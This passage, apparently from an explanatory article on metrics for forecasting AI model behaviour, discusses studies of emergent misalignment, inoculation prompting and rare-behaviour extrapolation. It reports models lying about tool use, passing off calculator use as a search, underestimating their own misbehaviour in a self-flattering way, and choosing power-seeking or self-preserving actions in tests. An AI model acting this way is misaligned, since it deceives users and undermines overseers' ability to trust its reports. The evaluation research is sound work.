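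Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) had to make such a choice in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. Inoculation prompting is meant to limit the harm from flawed training data by adding an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example, then leaving it out when people use the model. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without the instruction and 48.1% of the time with it, and some other prompts also brought the misalignment back.

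Kwon and colleagues predicted how strongly each of 18 prompts would do this by measuring how closely the prompt's activations resemble those from training. They calculated rho separately for each of five training datasets and averaged the results, which avoids the pooling problem. The average was 0.89 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 on a 14-billion-parameter one. Using similarity between the prompts' texts instead gave 0.67 and 0.51.

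Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest rho in a sweep across layers. A figure caption mentions held-out prompts, but they don't describe the split or state whether the final scores come from other prompts. They did use separate questions for reading activations and for measuring behaviour, which prevents a different kind of overlap. The text comparison had no layer to choose, so any luck in the choice favours their method. The choice probably inflated their scores by much less than the 0.5 in the example above, because neighbouring layers give similar results and the scores are averages over five datasets. In a second experiment, on whether prompts make a model write in capitals again, activations scored 0.90 and 0.92 while text similarity scored −0.24 and −0.19, a difference too large for the choice of layer to explain. The lead of 0.22 to 0.26 for misalignment is less secure.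 They could have settled whether it depends on the choice of layer, without new data, by choosing the layer on four datasets and scoring the fifth, then repeating this for each dataset.

Ong and colleagues use a nested procedure like this for their forecaster's one setting, which controls how strongly the map $W$ is simplified. For each held-out behaviour, they choose the setting using only the other behaviours. They choose the direct probe's layer in the same way, which gives it a similar advantage. However, they introduced the nested procedure after an earlier version with a fixed setting had performed worse than the direct probe on Gemma-3-12B. Nesting prevents a held-out behaviour from influencing its own forecast, but it doesn't correct for changing the method after seeing the results.

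Blandfort and Pawar guarded against this by writing down 13 expected outcomes before they scored the test set. Nine held, one held partly and three failed. On the development data, showing the test items to a model that wrote practice scenarios had improved forecasts by 0.22, but on the test set the difference was −0.01. The development data had also suggested that models had specific knowledge of their own misuse of tools, because their answers fitted their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour by 0.21. On the test set that difference was −0.11.

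## What if the size or the frequency of the behaviour matters?

A forecaster may correctly predict that a new model will give dangerous advice more often than the old one. The developer still needs to know whether this will happen once in a thousand replies or once in a million. At ten million replies a day, those rates mean 10,000 dangerous replies or ten. Rank correlation, sign agreement, AUROC and precision at k don't measure whether a forecast gets the rate right, because none of them depends on the scale of the forecasts.

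### What the four metrics ignore

If both forecasters in the invented example doubled every number, the order and the signs would stay the same, and so would every score on the four metrics. Other changes make little difference either:

| Change | Rank correlation | Sign agreement | AUROC | Precision at k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double every forecast | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Add the same number to every forecast | Same | Can change | Same | Same |
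| Apply any increasing transformation to the forecasts | Same | Same if no sign changes | Same | Same |
| Verbosity rises by 80 points instead of 24 | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The table applies to forecasts ranked from the largest rise to the largest fall. If they are ranked by absolute size instead, adding a constant can change their order, which can change the other three scores too. The last row shows that the size of a miss doesn't affect the scores. A forecast of +14 for verbosity would be wrong by 10 points in one case and 66 in the other, but all four scores would be the same.

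Checks that compare rankings have the same weakness. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* fine-tunes eight open-weight models on 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Judge models score each answer from 0 to 100, and by default an answer counts as misaligned below 30 and as coherent above 50. To test whether the results depend on these cutoffs, the study ranks the models under 15 combinations of cutoffs and correlates each ranking with the default one. This shows whether the same models remain the most susceptible, but not whether the effects stay the same size. The correlation would still be 1 if a stricter cutoff halved every model's shift, but would drop to 0.98 if the cutoff only swapped Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-4B, whose average shifts are 0.220 and 0.217.

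The study also reports raw shifts and starting rates, which readers need to judge the size of a change. For example, Gemma-4-31B's shift in deception is 0.43 on the benchmark's scale, which measures a rise as a share of the gap between the starting rate and 100%. The models' starting rates for deception were between 46% and 70%, so this is a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points.

A high rank correlation can also hide large errors for individual models. Most studies of emergent misalignment report a single misalignment rate, based on eight open-ended questions. Across 104 fine-tuned models, this rate has a rank correlation of 0.84 with the benchmark's average shift. Yet models trained on insecure code have a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions and a shift of 0.18 in discrimination on the benchmark.

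### Errors in percentage points

To measure the size of an error, the forecasts must be in the same units as the outcomes. Suppose one unit in the invented example stands for 20 percentage points, so that Forecaster 1's 0.70 for verbosity becomes a predicted rise of 14 points. With forecasts $f_j$ and measured shifts $s_j$, the two simplest measures are

$$\text{mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j |f_j - s_j|, \qquad \text{signed bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (f_j - s_j).$$

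| Forecast | Mean absolute error (points) | Signed bias (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forecaster 1 | 6.0 | −0.2 |
| Forecaster 2 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| Forecaster 1, every number doubled | 13.3 | −0.3 |
| "No change" for every behaviour | 8.7 | −0.1 |

Doubling Forecaster 1's numbers makes them much worse than predicting no change. Forecaster 2 has no bias only because its errors cancel out. Its predictions were 23 points too low on sycophancy and 26 points too high on refusal. Signed bias is therefore informative only alongside the absolute error.

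Signed bias is most useful when the errors lean in one direction, as they do when models describe themselves. In the tests by Blandfort and Pawar, models that had only a description of the situation underestimated their own rates by 19 percentage points on average, and by 42 points on the test of tool misuse under pressure. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models' estimates for themselves were 15 points lower (interval 11 to 19) than their estimates for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when the models could see the exact test items.

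On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, asking about the model itself raised the prediction, so the models weren't giving lower numbers to every question about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, which makes it weaker evidence than their planned analyses, but the pattern looks like flattery. A correlation can't detect it, because subtracting 15 points from every answer changes neither r nor rho. Adding 15 points back wouldn't fully correct the answers, because the order of the conditions also differs somewhat between the two questions.

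Another common measure, $R^2$, compares the squared errors with those of a constant forecast at the average outcome:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (s_j - f_j)^2}{\sum_j (s_j - \bar s)^2}.$$

Forecaster 1 has an $R^2$ of 0.56, which measures size and falls to −1.22 if every forecast doubles. However, many people also write $R^2$ for the square of Pearson's r, which does not measure size and stays at 0.64 when the forecasts double.

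This ambiguity affects a striking result in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which announces the method from *Anatomy of Post-Training* for predicting which behaviours preference data will strengthen or weaken. The announcement reports an $R^2$ of 0.9 "against what the model actually learns", but doesn't give the formula or list what was predicted. If 0.9 is a squared correlation, r is about 0.95, and every predicted change could still be twice the size of the actual change.

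Goodfire's $R^2$ of 0.9 could refer to concepts inside the model, clusters of training examples or behaviours measured in the model's answers. Only an $R^2$ over measured behaviours would directly describe what users will see. Squaring the steering study's rank correlation of 0.35 gives 0.12, but the gap between 0.12 and 0.9 means little unless we know what Goodfire scored.

Goodfire's own examples show why the choice of cases matters. The company expected the training data to increase sycophancy, but its tests found almost no overall change. However, the trained model flattered users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics. A forecast of "no change in sycophancy" would have had almost no error on average but missed this problem. In another test, Goodfire planted mentions of goblins in the training data, and the trained model brought them up in about half of its answers. The method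 traced this to the planted data, which is good evidence that it can find a strong effect, but not that it can predict the effect's size correctly.

### Stated probabilities

Some forecasters give a probability that an event will occur. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't:

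$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and one who always states the base rate π scores π(1 − π). In the test set of Chen and colleagues, failure modes emerged in 95 of 426 cases, or 22%, so always stating the base rate scores 0.173. Their decomposed forecaster, which combines four numbers available before training, scores 0.134, a modest improvement of 23%.

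A forecaster can have a bad Brier score for two different reasons, as an invented set of 100 datasets shows. Twenty of the datasets are harmful, and each forecaster sorts the 100 into the same two groups:

| Forecaster | Group of 20, 12 harmful | Group of 80, 8 harmful | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Calibrated | 60% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Alarmist | 90% | 40% | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Constant | 20% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.16 |

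If $n_k$ cases receive the stated probability $p_k$, and the event occurs in a share $o_k$ of them, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \pi)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\pi(1-\pi)}_{\text{base rate}}.$$

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Discrimination is how well the forecaster separates high-frequency cases from low-frequency ones. The calibrated forecaster scores 0 − 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.12. The alarmist discriminates equally well but overstates every probability by 30 points, which adds 0.09. The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so good calibration alone doesn't show skill.

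GPT-5.6 Sol's scores resemble the alarmist's. Given the same four numbers as the decomposed forecaster, the model has almost the same AUROC (0.79 against 0.80) but a Brier score of 0.206. Always predicting the base rate would give a better Brier score, and even guessing 40% every time would give about the same one. Inkling, the open-weight model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on the outcomes, has a much lower AUROC than GPT-5.6 Sol (0.68) but a better Brier score (0.165).

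Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. With enough past outcomes, a developer can replace each stated probability with how often the predicted outcome occurred when the forecaster gave that probability. Replacing 90% with 60% and 40% with 10% would make the alarmist's forecasts match the calibrated forecaster's. Adjusting the probabilities this way wouldn't help a forecaster who can't separate the harmful datasets from the rest.

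Chen and colleagues also report the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies after grouping similar forecasts. It is 0.05 for the decomposed forecaster and 0.11 to 0.12 for frontier models asked directly.

The Brier score is almost useless for rare events. If a harm occurs once in a thousand replies and the forecast is one in a million, the error adds only about 0.000001 to the expected score.

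### How often will it happen after release?

For rare behaviours, the ratio between the forecast rate and the actual rate is more informative than the difference. If $p$ is the forecast and $r$ the actual rate, the symmetric multiplicative error is

$$\max\left(\frac{p}{r},\ \frac{r}{p}\right).$$

A perfect forecast has an error of 1, and a forecast that is half or double the actual rate has an error of 2. Forecasting one in a million when the actual rate is one in a thousand, or the reverse, gives an error of 1,000, although the two rates differ by less than 0.1 percentage points.

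Williams and colleagues at OpenAI use this measure to score forecasts of how often a new model will misbehave after release. Their method, deployment simulation, replays old conversations with the new model:

1. Take recent conversations with a model already in use, remove personal details, and pick a user message at random from each.
2. Keep the conversation up to that message and have the new model write the next reply.
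3. Have a separate model check each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast.
4. After release, run the same checks on real conversations with the new model.

They made forecasts for 60 pairs of a category and a release, covering GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts for the first two releases were retrospective. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release, because they had improved the method in the meantime, but before looking at the outcomes. A category with no cases would make the ratio infinite, so they estimate each rate as $(K + \tfrac12)/(N + 1)$, where $K$ is the number of cases among $N$ replies.

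Over the 60 pairs, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates have a Pearson correlation of 0.91. This shows that the forecasts separate common misbehaviours from rare ones, but not that the predicted rates are accurate. Multiplying every forecast by ten would add 1 to each base-10 logarithm and leave the correlation at 0.91.

A high correlation is also easy to achieve here, because GPT-5.4's actual rates range widely, from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. The correlation across the 20 categories, calculated from the published rates, is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the prediction.

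| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate | Multiplicative error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The multiplicative errors are more informative. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average across the three releases, and 15 of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were within a factor of two. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search.

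All five forecasts for GPT-5.4 that missed by more than a factor of two were too low. The symmetric error doesn't show this, because it treats a forecast of half the actual rate the same as a forecast of double the rate. For safety, an underestimate is usually worse, so an evaluator should also report the average of $\log(p/r)$, which keeps the sign of the error. For GPT-5.4, this average corresponds to forecasts about a third below the actual rates.

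Keeping the sign also lets us trace an error to its source. The researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which removes any difference between old and new users' messages. The remaining error comes from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the tools behave. These differences caused most of the largest errors, and without them the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

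Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with two baselines. The first uses challenging prompts, real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For each of nine categories, they fitted a line relating past models' results on these prompts to their actual rates, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. The simulation was closer to the actual rate in six of the nine. Its advantage was clearest for help with non-violent crimes. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the challenging prompts in this category, so the baseline predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4.

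The second baseline, repeating the previous model's rates, was harder to beat. For this comparison, they used the negative log-likelihood. Up to a constant, it measures how improbable the observed count would be if the forecast were true:

$$-\big(K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big).$$

The simulation did better than the old rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The average would favour the simulation without one category, invented facts, where its forecast was much worse than the old rate. The log-likelihood gives common misbehaviours far more weight than rare ones, so it penalises the 2.5-fold miss on invented facts about forty times as heavily as the 3.5-fold miss on extremist content. Multiplicative error weights all categories equally, and by that measure the simulation is marginally ahead on GPT-5.4, with a geometric average of 1.75 against 1.80 (lower is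 better).

The simulation is more useful when rates change. In eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it predicted the new rate more accurately than the old rate did. A developer can't identify these categories in advance, but a forecast that only repeats old rates will always miss the changes. Outside auditors, who have no access to OpenAI's conversations, can replay WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. This raises the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the predictions are still accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones.

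### Behaviours too rare to appear in tests

A simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from small tests to larger deployments. They rely on the fact that a query can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if no harmful answer appears in the test. Their method has four steps:

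1. For each test query, estimate the probability $p$ that an answer shows the behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in $n$ should exceed. This is the forecast for the worst of $n$ queries.

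They used between 100 and 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, which is up to almost three orders of magnitude more. Their method fitted a line to the top ten test queries, and they compared it with fitting a log-normal distribution to all of them.

| Score for the worst-query forecast | Extrapolated line | Log-normal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average absolute error in the probability | below 0.02 | below 0.02 |
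| Average absolute error in its base-10 logarithm | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

Both methods look excellent by absolute error only because the probabilities are so small. A log error of 1.7 means a prediction is off by a factor of about 50. Absolute error was informative in tests of whether a model chooses power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions, because the probabilities were larger. The line's average absolute error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal.

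Jones and colleagues also report that the line came within one order of magnitude of the actual worst-query probability 72% of the time. If this covers the same forecasts as the average of 1.7, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average alone wouldn't show that the method is usually close but sometimes badly wrong. Some error is unavoidable, since two deployments of the same size will contain different worst queries.

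A developer may also want to know whether a forecast holds at several deployment sizes. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, check this with one large set of held-out inputs by measuring the error at each rank. Let $Y^{(j)}$ be the $j$-th highest score among $N$ deployment inputs, and $\hat Q_j$ the line's forecast for that rank. The error is

$$\hat Q_j - Y^{(j)},$$

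so a positive error means that the forecast was too high. About $j$ in $N$ inputs score at least as high as the $j$-th, which is what one would expect of the highest score among $N/j$ inputs. With 10,000 deployment inputs, rank 1 therefore tests the forecast for a deployment of 10,000, rank 10 for 1,000 and rank 100 for 100.

Schwarzer and Niekum weight the squared errors at these 100 ranks so that each tenfold increase in deployment size counts equally. An unweighted average would mostly measure accuracy for small deployments, because 90 of the ranks correspond to fewer than 1,000 inputs.

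Whether the forecast is too high or too low depends on what the test set contains. Random variation among the top test scores tends to push the forecast slightly too high, but it can be far too low if the deployment includes a rare, risky kind of input that is missing from the test set. Schwarzer and Niekum used the method on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by 1.8 orders of magnitude in one example. The safe-looking 34% in the earlier study therefore doesn't apply to every kind of prompt.

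Schwarzer and Niekum then fine-tuned models to make the forecasts more accurate, using the forecast error as the training target. In one experiment, the model had to keep a password secret. Without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. When they added a safeguard that ignored any training signal that would have raised a risk score, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60 and the highest leak probability also fell.
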